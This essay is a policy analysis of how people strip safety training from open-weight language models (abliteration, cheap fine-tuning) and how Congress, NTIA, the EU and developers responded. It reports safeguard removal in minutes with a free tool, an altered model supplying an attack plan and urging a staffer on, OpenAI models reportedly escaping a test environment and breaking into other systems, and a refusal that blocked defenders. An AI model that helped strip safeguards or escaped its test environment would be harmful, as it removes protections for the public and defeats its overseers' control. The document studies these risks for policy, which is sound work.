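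Andy Ogles, who chairs the committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, was struck that most of the tools were "readily off-the-shelf and easy to access", which he said made them more likely to reach the wrong person. In a video quoted by WXXI News, he instead said the software was "on kind of the black market" and that people could use it to build weapons of mass destruction. His first description was the accurate one, since abliterated models are free to download from an ordinary website. The difference matters for policy because a public download page is a problem for the company that hosts it as well as for the police. The members had seen a model write about weapons of mass destruction, which falls far short of building one.

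The session's clearest result was an invitation to repeat it. On 1 September, six NCITE researchers and eight students set up seven laptop stations at an exhibition for members of Congress, staff and other federal employees. NCITE (2026) reports that Don Bacon, the congressman for Omaha, had not known about abliterated models before. At one station, a congressional staffer asked for an attack plan and received one. He then asked, "Should I do this?", and the model answered that he should.

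It is harder to trace a law or an investigation to the April session. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican who called what he saw "really scary", had already asked the Government Accountability Office in March to study how extremists could use AI. The committee had passed his bill on the same subject the previous autumn, according to the newsletter Control Plane. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) opened a joint investigation in April, but into the risks of adopting Chinese models. Ogles held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity on 4 June. Hendrix (2026) lists witnesses from Google, an industry forum, a security company and a digital rights group, but none from NCITE.

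Members responded much faster to an actual incident. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into other organisations' systems. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that a bill to let the government order the shutdown of dangerous models followed within days. In August, Ogles and the senior Democrat on his subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing in a letter described in House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). The timing suggests that the incident prompted the bill, though its sponsors may have been working on it for some time and the demonstrations may have made some members more receptive.

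### Ten minutes with Llama 3.3

In May 2026, the Financial Times published tests it had run with the AI security company Alice. According to the article in The Irish Times, the Financial Times used Weidmann's free tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

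Alice evaluates safety for AI developers, so it gains business when companies worry about altered models. Its chief executive, Noam Schwartz, told the newspaper that "the genie is out of the bottle" and that society needed to prepare. Alice's commercial interest is a good reason to be careful with its account of the danger, but it matters less for the ten-minute figure, because the newspaper did the work itself. The newspaper also named both the model and the tool, so anyone can try to repeat it. Kawin Ethayarajh, an assistant professor at the University of Chicago, also said that removing safeguards had become much easier for the average person.

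Llama 3.3 was an easy test because its original safeguards were already unusually weak, as Dombrowski and colleagues had found. The poison question is also weak evidence of added danger, since a lethal dose is the kind of single fact found in reference books. The credit card code is better evidence, if it worked. The stories needed no checking because the text itself is the harm in that kind of material.

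Alice did not tell Meta, Google or GitHub about its findings before sharing them with the newspaper. A warning would have been most useful to GitHub, which hosts the tool and could have reconsidered doing so. All three had a chance to comment before publication. Google called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models", GitHub defended its policy on such code, and Meta declined to comment.

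An unskilled reader probably learned more of practical use from the article than from the BadLlama paper, because the article named a free program that removes safety training in minutes. The program was already popular, so most of its users can't have learned of it from the article. Still, the article could have reported the ten-minute figure without naming the program, though that would have made the claim harder for readers to check.

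### What an audience can judge

Other groups have shown officials similar answers from models with unaltered weights. CivAI, a non-profit, built an app that got older models from Google and Anthropic to give what looked like instructions for making dangerous pathogens. By January 2026 it had given about two dozen private demonstrations in Washington, according to TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*. Pluribus News reports that its founders have also presented to state lawmakers and to staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In an earlier demonstration, in 2023, the geneticist Kevin Esvelt got ChatGPT to give accurate instructions for assembling a pathogen, according to a New York Times article carried by the MIT Media Lab.

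| Demonstration | What people had done to the model | Compared with a model that refuses? | Compared with a web search? | Did specialists check the answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris, September 2023 | Stripped its safeguards | Not reported | Only in Zuckerberg's retort | Not reported |
| CivAI, by January 2026 | Coaxed it through an app | Not reported | Not reported | Yes, by CivAI's account |
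| NCITE, April 2026 | Abliterated it | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Financial Times and Alice, May 2026 | Removed its refusals with a free tool | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |

CivAI's app shows only that certain older models answered certain requests, but a legislator who watches it could easily conclude that open-weight models are the problem, or that closed ones are. NCITE hid the names of the models it showed, which kept the session from advertising particular downloads but also kept members from learning who had made the original models, how capable they were and which company to question.

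Live demonstrations have an advantage over papers because viewers can choose the question. Garbarino asked his own and saw whatever came back, whereas readers of a paper see answers that its authors selected. Pedro Allende, an under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, which funds NCITE, called typing a request "irreplaceable" for a member of Congress. A demonstration can also correct a plain mistake. CivAI's Siddharth Hiregowdara told TIME that the app shocked some congressional staff because an AI company's lobbyists had assured them two weeks earlier that safeguards prevented such answers. One counterexample is enough to refute that assurance, even if the demonstration has no controls.

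It can't settle how much the answers help. Two quantities are easy to confuse:

gain in compliance = P(answer | altered model) − P(answer | original model)

gain in ability = P(success | altered model and web) − P(success | web alone)

The vertical bar means "given", so the second line compares a person's chance of carrying out a harmful plan with and without the altered model. NCITE's attack plan is a single observation of the quantity in the first line, which laboratory studies have measured on hundreds of requests. The difference in the second line could be close to zero even when the first quantity is close to one. For instance, a person who gets a model to answer a question about nuclear bombs still has no fissile material.

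Most audiences also cannot tell whether an answer is right. The TIME reporter admitted being unable to confirm that the recipes would work, and Google said it could not verify them without reviewing the research. Hiregowdara said that independent biologists and virologists had found the steps "by and large correct", but Anthropic's own trials had placed one of the two models below the company's danger threshold. Both findings could be true, since a novice may fail in the laboratory even with largely correct instructions. A legislator who hears only Hiregowdara's result will be more worried than one who hears both.

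Security specialists learned little from the April session. HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI systems, wrote that practitioners had known about the threat for some time and that only its visibility had changed. This is hardly a criticism, because the session was meant to make the threat visible to Congress. The presenters also gave almost no instruction to people who might misuse the models. Publicity around such events may give slightly more. For example, NCITE's article on the September exhibition explains that the models are free and that outsiders cannot trace what a person asks them.

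### When the information is already online

Zuckerberg's reply addressed the right question, which is how much risk removing a model's refusals adds. If a search engine gives the same help, the added risk is small, however alarming the model's answer looks. None of the demonstrations in Washington measured this marginal risk. The reply works well against several of their examples, since a search would probably find a congressman's public appearances and office address about as quickly as Garbarino's model did, and would certainly find the lethal dose of a well-known poison.

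Finding a web page is no better a test than reading out a model's answer. The page may be wrong or cover only one step of twenty, and the person who found it may not be able to tell. To show that the model added nothing, Zuckerberg would have needed to compare how far people got with the model and with web pages. Harris would have needed the same comparison to show that it added something. Zuckerberg's reply was also only about Llama 2. It was probably right about that model, but it is weak evidence about open-weight models three years newer.

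Unlike a list of search results, a model can also assemble scattered facts into a plan for one person's circumstances, which saves time and may matter most to someone who wouldn't know what to search for. It can also correct mistakes. CivAI's app had a button that made the model clarify any step, and Hiregowdara said the answers included the practical laboratory tips that people expect AI to lack. This kind of help is a better reason for concern than any single recipe, but it depends on the model being right, because a novice who trusts a confident wrong correction is worse off than one who gets no correction.

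Encouragement is a different kind of risk because it doesn't depend on what the model knows, so Zuckerberg's reply does not address it. Samuel Hunter of NCITE told NPR that he worried more about altered models encouraging users than about the information they provide. He described a "bubbly persona" that praises the idea of building a bomb, and imagined its effect on somebody with no other social contact. The evidence for this risk is still limited. The staffer who asked whether to go ahead was not planning anything, one reply shows little about how often a model gives it, and a lonely person can also find encouragement on extremist forums. Better evidence would require studying how people behave after long conversations with such a model, which is difficult to do ethically.

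Comparing a model with the web is much easier. NCITE could add an eighth laptop with an ordinary search engine, ask members to put the same questions to both machines, and have a specialist mark the answers without knowing which machine gave them. Members would see which answers they could have found with a search engine, though an afternoon's comparison would not be a proper trial.

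## Traces of the research in laws and government reports

Laws and government reports are easier to check for the research's influence than a legislator's memory of a meeting, because they have dates, stated reasons and sometimes footnotes. But influence comes in degrees, and it is easy to claim more of it than the evidence supports.

| Degree of influence | Evidence for it | How that evidence can mislead |
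|---|---|---|
| Cited | An official document names a removal demonstration | Officials may add a footnote to a conclusion they had already reached |
| Premise accepted | Officials reason from the fact that people can remove safety training | They may have learned it from hobbyists or the press |
| Rule changed | A law or formal policy takes removable safeguards into account | Lawmakers may have wanted the same rule for other reasons |
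| Outcome changed | A developer withholds or alters a model, or misuse falls | The developer may have acted for commercial reasons |

A government can accept that fine-tuning removes safety training without citing any research, or cite a paper and then reject what its authors wanted. For each document, it helps to ask what officials would probably have done if nobody had published the research.

### One finding and two policies

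When Lermen and colleagues announced their result in 2023, they asked Meta to reconsider publishing its powerful models. They argued more generally that developers must restrict access to models whose behavior they can't control. They acknowledged that open weights help some safety research, but expected the harm from future releases to outweigh the benefits.

Henderson and colleagues, who ran the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment, pointed out in a Stanford brief of January 2024 that ten examples had undone many of the safeguards of a closed model as well as an open one. They therefore advised policymakers to focus less on whether a model is open or closed, and more on how people use it and what companies do to reduce the risks. They wanted customers to receive a warning that fine-tuning may weaken a model's safeguards. They also wanted governments to encourage companies to share their safety tools,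 so that customers could restore what fine-tuning had removed.

A simple expression shows how similar experiments can support both positions:

net benefit of restricting open weights = (H_open − H_closed) − B

The case for restricting the publication of a model's weights depends on the harm to expect from misuse if the developer publishes them, the harm to expect if it only sells access, and the value of everything useful that a restriction would prevent. An experiment on a downloaded Llama model strengthens the case by raising the estimate of harm from published weights, while an experiment on OpenAI's fine-tuning service weakens it by raising the estimate of harm from models that are only sold as a service. Neither team measured any of these quantities, so each had to rely on judgement to get from its results to a policy.

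The difficult step for Lermen and colleagues is getting from the claim that safety training does not prevent misuse to the claim that the misuse would do enough harm to justify a restriction. Their case depended on future models being more dangerous and on what other developers did. If Meta had stopped publishing weights and a competitor had published an equally capable model, most of the risk would have remained and some of the benefits would have been lost.

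Henderson and colleagues treated two models as similarly risky because both were easy to alter, but a vendor can still intervene after a customer has altered a model. The researchers conceded that closed models might become easier to protect in future, with some loss of privacy. OpenAI's decision to close its fine-tuning service has since widened the difference between open and closed models, so the brief fits early 2024 better than 2026. The brief's request to warn customers still applies, because customers who fine-tune a model can accidentally remove its refusals.

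### Concern that came before the papers

Members of Congress were worried about open weights before the first of these papers appeared. In a U.S. Senate (2023) letter dated 6 June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Mark Zuckerberg to account for the spread of LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2. Meta had offered the model to approved researchers that February, and the full version was on BitTorrent within days.

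The senators complained that Meta appeared to have done little to stop LLaMA from answering dangerous requests. They pointed out that LLaMA wrote a note from someone pretending to be a son in need of money, while ChatGPT refused to. They also recognised that released models would always be available to criminals, and asked whether Meta had a policy on which models were too capable to release.

Blumenthal and Hawley complained that LLaMA had hardly any safety training, so they did not mention anyone removing it. Meta added safety training to Llama 2-Chat the following month, and that October several teams showed how easily other people could remove it. Their papers were therefore new evidence for the two senators that a developer could fix the fault they had complained about and still leave the weights open to misuse.

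It is hard to find a law that followed from these papers. Blumenthal and Hawley wrote a framework for AI legislation that included licences for companies doing high-risk work and an independent oversight body. Blumenthal still called it a draft at a hearing on 17 September 2024, nearly a year after the papers appeared (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*).

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which covered "dual-use foundation models". NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) quotes the order's definition. These are large, general models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that could easily be modified to do so. A model met the definition even if its developer had added technical safeguards against such uses. Section 4.6 of the order, which commissioned the NTIA report, also gave the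 removal of safeguards as an example of the risks of publishing weights.

The drafters had thus accepted the central premise of the removal demonstrations. The BadLlama paper came out one day after the order, so the published version could not have been a source. Other research on removal could have been, since Qi and colleagues had posted their paper on 5 October, but a long order that involves many agencies takes more than three weeks to write. The drafters could also have learned the same thing from the LLaMA leak or from Tristan Harris's claim at the Senate forum in September.

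The definition also left out a large part of the problem because it applied only to models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and NTIA treated anything below 10 billion as outside it. Many uncensored derivatives are smaller than that. They are probably not the most dangerous models, but NTIA's *Policy Approaches* notes that people make AI-generated child sexual abuse material with models well below the threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the order gave the premise only a brief place in federal policy.

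### What NTIA heard, cited and decided

NTIA asked for public comments in February 2024 and received 332. Two of them show how people with different interests used the same fact.

In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, Caleb Withers (2024) of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote that people with access to a model's weights could reverse its safety training "at relative ease and low cost". He made this point as part of a larger argument that Chinese laboratories could download American models they would have struggled to build, even though American controls on chip exports were meant to limit the models they could train. He suggested that the United States might encourage the spread of models about as good as China's, or slightly better, and discourage the release of its most advanced ones.

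Meta also conceded that safeguards could be removed, but made removal sound harder than it was. It wrote that "a sophisticated and resourced developer" with the model code might remove them. Someone with much less skill and far fewer resources might too, since Yang and colleagues had needed one hour on one GPU, and Qi and colleagues had followed Meta's own fine-tuning instructions. In the same passage, Meta cited two news articles about jailbreaks to support its account of altered safeguards, although the fine-tuning papers were already public and mostly about its own model.

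Meta's other arguments did not depend on how hard it was to remove safety training. The company admitted that it could not patch a released model like ordinary software. But it said that outside scrutiny helped developers find faults, that closed models could leak, and that criminals did not need a language model to write phishing emails. It also warned that if the United States restricted open models, other countries would supply them instead. It cited as a precedent the old export controls on encryption in web browsers, many of which the government later withdrew.

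In its July 2024 report, NTIA cited two of the removal demonstrations. Its chapter on public safety cites Gade and colleagues twice. One note repeats their price of less than $200 for removing the safeguards, and the other supports the statement that people with a model's weights can strip out its safeguards. NTIA cited Zhan and colleagues for the point that customers can also get around a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. The notes to these passages do not name Lermen and colleagues or Qi and colleagues.

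The research therefore passed the first test, and NTIA's choice to mention the price in a footnote gives some support to Gade's hunch that a price would strengthen the argument. But the agency did not always cite this research for the finding. In NTIA's *Background* chapter, the plainest statement that hostile actors can fine-tune away safeguards and share the result cites two other works. One is a news story about the LLaMA leak, and the other is *Sleeper Agents*, a paper about deceptive behaviour that survives safety training, which is nearly the opposite problem. Officials seem to have regarded the claim as common knowledge and cited these works more to illustrate it than to prove it.

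NTIA also disagreed with the Stanford brief. The agency accepted that people could alter closed models through fine-tuning services, but noted that vendors could moderate the data and mix in safety examples. These measures did not reliably work once the weights were public. On this question, the agency's position was closer to that of Lermen and colleagues.

NTIA still did not recommend restricting open-weight models. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be, and advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act. The main reason was its definition of marginal risk. To count, a risk had to be greater for open-weight models than for closed ones, and greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines. It also had to come from future releases, beyond the risk from weights that were already public.

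A removal demonstration could hardly meet those conditions. BadLlama is some evidence that open models pose more risk than closed ones, but the GPT-4 experiment by Zhan and colleagues is evidence against it. Neither study compared the altered model with a search engine. And an experiment on Llama 2 can't show what the next model would add, because Llama 2 was already public. To satisfy NTIA, someone would have needed to remove the refusals from a stronger, unreleased model and show that it gave people dangerous help they could not get elsewhere. Usually only the developer could run that experiment.

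Industry pressure may have influenced NTIA's choice of this test, but it is a poor explanation by itself. Meta, Microsoft and GitHub all asked for the test, which favours companies that publish weights. NTIA also lists support from academics, civil liberties groups and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which takes the threat of biological weapons seriously.

NTIA also warned that restrictions could slow safety research and drive talent and investment abroad, and would achieve little if other countries did not follow. Some commenters thought the First Amendment protected publishing weights, as some courts had found for software.

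The capability of the models probably mattered most. NTIA judged that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. If removing a model's refusals exposes nothing that a search engine would not, the ease of removing them is not a strong reason to keep the weights private. The arguments about talent and foreign competition would apply just as well to a very dangerous model, yet NTIA explicitly left room to restrict such a model.

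Without the BadLlama paper, the report would have lost two citations and a memorable price. Its recommendation would very likely have been the same.

### A veto, a plan and a code

California came closer to a binding rule in August 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill put safety duties on developers of the most expensive models and required them to consider how other people might modify those models after release, a risk that the removal demonstrations illustrate. Large developers opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it selected models by size and cost when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. His objection has some merit, since the bill would mostly have missed small uncensored models, but his veto left those models unregulated as well.

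Federal policy then moved away from what Lermen and colleagues wanted. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration left the choice between open and closed release to developers and promised open models a supportive environment. The administration could accept that people can remove safeguards and still take this position, because it gave more weight to the strategic value of having the world build on American models.

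People have therefore cited competition with China in support of opposite policies. In 2024 Withers argued for care with America's best models because Chinese laboratories could download them. By October 2026 the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) described Chinese models as the global default for open weights and proposed a legal safe harbour for American developers who publish their weights. The country with the most to lose from a restriction had changed in between, though nothing about fine-tuning had.

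The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, reflects the finding. Developers who sign it commit to making the safeguards on their most capable models sufficiently robust under hostile pressure, and the code lists fine-tuning attacks as an example. Signatories must also take account of how they release a model. Following the code is a recognised way of complying with the EU's AI Act. Meta declined to sign.

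The research seems more likely to have changed this commitment than any other rule, because the idea of a "fine-tuning attack" comes from this literature. But by 2025 there were many such papers, and crediting any one team would be guesswork. The commitment is also hard to keep. Hossain and colleagues later broke the safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested. If the EU reads the code strictly, the developer of a very capable open-weight model can't rely on refusals at all and must show that the model is safe without them.

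Scientific advice to governments now assumes that safeguards can be removed from open-weight models. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues treat this as an established weakness and ask how many people will actually do this and whether training that resists removal can be made to work. By October 2026, the press was also presenting the weakness as background that readers should know, as in the CBS News headline *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

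### The open letter of July 2026

The largest public argument about open weights began in July 2026, when the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled the best American systems. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of somebody else's. The Treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions. Reports also spread that officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

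On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other signatories published a letter defending open weights, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI and Google signed within days. The signatories warned against "premature restrictions". They also claimed that open models could make AI safer, according to the TechRadar headline *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'*.

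Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a post on 27 July, reprinted in IT-Online's *Anthropic lays out its position on Open Weights* (2026). He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and said his company had never advocated a ban. But he thought open-weight models might carry more risk than closed ones, because it is very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw the weights. Lermen and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023, though Amodei did not credit them or anyone else.

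He then rejected the ban under discussion, which would stop American businesses from using these models. It would not stop misuse, he wrote, because people with bad intentions are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The removal demonstrations support his argument, since a criminal who wants Kimi K3 without refusals can download it from anywhere and alter it, or wait for somebody else to do so. A rule meant to prevent that has to bind the developer before the weights are public, and Kimi K3's developer was in China.

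Amodei asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Like Henderson and colleagues, he would apply the same rule to both kinds of model. But a strict test that accounts for fine-tuning would stop more open releases than closed ones, which is closer to what Lermen and colleagues wanted.

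According to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, he also disputed the letter's claims about safety. He doubted that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In his example from biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence could take years to put in place.

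The signatories also had a good example to support their case. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems that month, Hugging Face's staff first asked a commercial model for help responding, but its safeguards blocked them. They used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. According to The Indian Express, the commercial model was probably Anthropic's. Attackers and defenders in cybersecurity often need to ask the same question, so a model that refuses to answer it also blocks the defenders. The example doesn't answer Amodei's point about biology, where defenders need vaccines and factories as well as information.

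Commercial interest could explain much of what both sides said. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and cheap open ones compete with them. Masnick (2026), in *open weights*, notes that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model and accuses it of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe is more generous. He thinks many people at these companies sincerely hold their views about safety, but that the companies have little to protect them from cheaper rivals. The same article cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models had come within about four months of the best closed American ones.

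Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Meta had been publishing weights for three years. Nearly everybody in the dispute stood to gain from their own position, so their interests don't show who was right. Amodei already accepted that people can remove safeguards, and the letter's signatories were arguing about benefits and about China, so a cheaper demonstration would probably have changed nobody's position that July.

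### Powers to stop a release

Later in 2026, American legislators became more willing to consider blocking models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft in which Senate negotiators proposed a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. The bill would also have overridden state AI laws. In July, Senator Mark Warner had called for mandatory safety tests.

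Anthropic wrote its own bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and submit to regular outside review. The government could halt a model only if officials could foresee it soon causing over $1 billion in damage, or killing or badly injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

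A refusal rate would not help the department much in such a case. The department would need evidence of what the model could help someone do, and a removal demonstration alone provides little. But if a developer planned to publish the weights and told the judge that the model refuses dangerous requests, the department could use the research as a strong answer. The judge would have good reason to ask what the model could do after someone fine-tuned it. This may be the most practical legal use of the findings, and it needs no new demonstration.

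An order would also have to come before an open release, because a judge cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work only at the right places, because developers lose control of a model once they publish it. The framework behind Anthropic's bill would also cover a developer only if it builds very large models and has either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, so it would not cover a hobbyist who strips a model's refusals.

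None of this had become settled law by December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require more reporting of safety incidents and audits of AI systems that help to build new ones. The changes it describes do not mention altered weights. More than two dozen House members had formed a caucus on AI safety, which plans to investigate cases in which AI systems malfunction or are compromised. The bill's changes and the caucus both look more like responses to the summer's accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic than to fine-tuning research.

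Voters had given Congress another reason to act. In an NBC exit poll from the November elections, more than half said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The measures with the strongest bipartisan support concerned China. Lau and colleagues note that the Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both backed adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Those limits might slow the training of the next Chinese open-weight model, but they do nothing to stop people from removing the refusals of models that are already public.

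Chinese companies themselves came closest to the outcome that Lermen and colleagues wanted. Alibaba's Qwen series is among the world's most downloaded families of open-weight models. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson report that the company presented its latest flagship Qwen without publishing the weights. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their new models before release.

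These decisions followed an October 2026 proposal by China's Ministry of Commerce to ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The ministry might also restrict the overseas use of language models that it considers "world-leading". Ding and Anderson quote an analyst who thinks that Beijing increasingly sees such abilities as strategic assets. A government with that view would want to keep a powerful model at home even if nobody could remove its safeguards.

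Fear of misuse also played a part. Researchers at CrowdStrike, a security company, had said in October that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' hacking ability, and soon their biological ability, would become great enough to do real harm. He and the ministry were both talking about what models can do. Removable safeguards make that ability more worrying, because a developer who publishes the weights can't count on refusals to contain it, but only the ability had changed since 2023.

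The Chinese companies also chose measures that fit the research better than more safety training would have. If Alibaba does not publish a model's weights, outsiders can fine-tune the model only through a service the company sells. Reductions in a model's hacking skills are less certain to last, because cheap fine-tuning may restore the skills if the developer has only trained the model not to use them.

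## What developers test before releasing weights

In one of the removal demonstrations, Lermen and colleagues strongly recommended that anyone deciding whether to release a model's weights first evaluate what other people could do to it by fine-tuning. Developers could do this without waiting for a law. Outsiders can check whether they have, because developers describe their tests in model cards (the documents that accompany a release) and in published safety frameworks.

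Lermen and colleagues found no discussion of hostile fine-tuning in Meta's paper on Llama 2, and developers seem to have kept leaving it out after the first demonstrations. According to Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Google and Meta both estimated the possible harm from their 2024 releases, Gemma and Llama 3, by measuring how often the models refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues work for OpenAI, a competitor, and their one-sentence summary may leave out other tests the two companies ran.

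A business can use a model's refusal rate to estimate how a chatbot built on that model will treat customers. The rate is nearly useless for predicting what a misuser could do, because a misuser would alter the model first.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. NTIA had in effect asked for this kind of evidence in 2024, when it wanted to know what a future release would add to the risk from models already available to download.

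The researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero and its general ability held up, much as in the experiments on Llama 2. They then went further than the 2023 teams by training one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking. They left out the third danger that OpenAI tracks, a model's ability to improve AI systems, because gpt-oss was not close to a worrying level of that ability.

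Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, which is at least 5,000 times the $200 in the Llama 2 papers. OpenAI wanted to know the worst that a skilled, well-funded group could do, whereas the earlier teams had shown what a competent person could do cheaply.

They compared the model with the level that OpenAI calls High and with the best open-weight models of the time, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below that level, so o3 served as a reference point.

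In biology, the training made a large difference to some scores. One test requires written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%. A developer that tested only the released model would not have learned how much it knew about the topic. On questions about finding faults in laboratory procedures, however, even the altered model did worse than experts. The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three.

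The hacking results were quite different. The original model had never refused these tests, so the extra training had no refusals to remove, and it improved results on professional-level hacking contests by less than the margin of error. In simulated company networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed a single attack without hints. The model tended to fail for basic reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably get someone caught if they were attacking a live system.

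OpenAI concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field and that gpt-oss would add little to what existing open-weight models offered, and it released the gpt-oss weights. Like Lermen and colleagues, it kept the altered versions private and published only an outline of how it made them.

### How much the result proves

OpenAI compared its altered model with competitors' models that it had not altered, apart from getting around their refusals. That sounds unfair, but the bias runs against OpenAI's own conclusion. If A is a model's score on a test of dangerous ability, then

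measured lead = A(gpt-oss, altered) − A(rival, unaltered)

true lead = A(gpt-oss, altered) − A(rival, altered)

An attacker whose training made a rival model worse could go back to the original. The true lead therefore can't be larger than the measured one, provided OpenAI measured both scores properly.

The score for gpt-oss is more likely to be wrong. If OpenAI's researchers failed to get the most out of their own model, they understated both its lead and its absolute danger. They admit that their training data was fairly small and that they gave the model only basic tools. They also did not try restoring the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out before pre-training. Most of their tests used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones, and nobody measured whether a novice would get further with the altered model than without it.

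OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes an outside review of some of this testing by METR (which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities), the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, and the researcher Daniel Kang. OpenAI showed them an early draft and unpublished details of the training, and its researchers answered their questions for an hour. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, 12 of which they marked as most urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the most urgent. As a result of the review, it added a test of laboratory troubleshooting based on procedures that are not online.

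One of the urgent recommendations that OpenAI turned down was to give the model several attempts in every test and keep the best one. The company had done this in some tests and expected little gain from doing it in the rest. It may well have been right, but following the recommendation could have raised the altered model's scores.

SecureBio also ran its own tests on the model OpenAI had altered. On average, the model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web access. This is useful confirmation, but SecureBio's tests would not have shown whether OpenAI's training was too weak.

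A passed test also doesn't show what the company would have done if the model had failed. OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss, and its own Safety Advisory Group reached the conclusion that allowed it. The study would be stronger evidence of restraint if OpenAI had said beforehand which scores would stop the release.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that if developers compare each new model only with existing ones, a series of releases, each barely better than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking significant. They therefore ask developers to consider absolute risk as well. Their hacking results are already out of date, as Kimi K3 showed a year later when it succeeded against a simulated network, so each new model needs its own test.

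### What Meta has reported since

Meta released two open-weight models in the second half of 2026. The table compares what Meta published about them with what developers had reported about earlier releases. It covers only American companies, so it does not show what Mistral, Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba do. It also omits Google's releases since 2024.

| Release | Reported for the model with its safeguards | Reported for a version with its safeguards removed |
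|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat, Meta, July 2023 | Toxicity scores and results of human attacks | Nothing, according to Lermen and colleagues |
| Gemma and Llama 3, Google and Meta, 2024 | Refusals, according to Wallace and colleagues | Nothing, according to Wallace and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI, August 2025 | Harmful answers and resistance to jailbreaks | Scores after training for biology and for hacking |
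| Muse Glimmer, Meta, August 2026 | Privacy, resistance to hijacking, biology and chemistry scores | No such test described |
| Muse Spark Open, Meta, October 2026 | "Strong safeguards", without figures in the announcement | Not specified in the announcement |

Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and runs on a well-equipped home computer. Its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, lists refusal of harmful requests among the things Meta tested but gives no refusal rate. Meta rated the model's chemical and biological risk as "moderate or lower" after running several tests of scientific knowledge. It gave the same rating for hacking and loss of control without testing either, reasoning that the model is weaker than Muse Spark, which had already received that rating.

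The card is also informative about other companies' models, because Meta ran the science tests on three of them.

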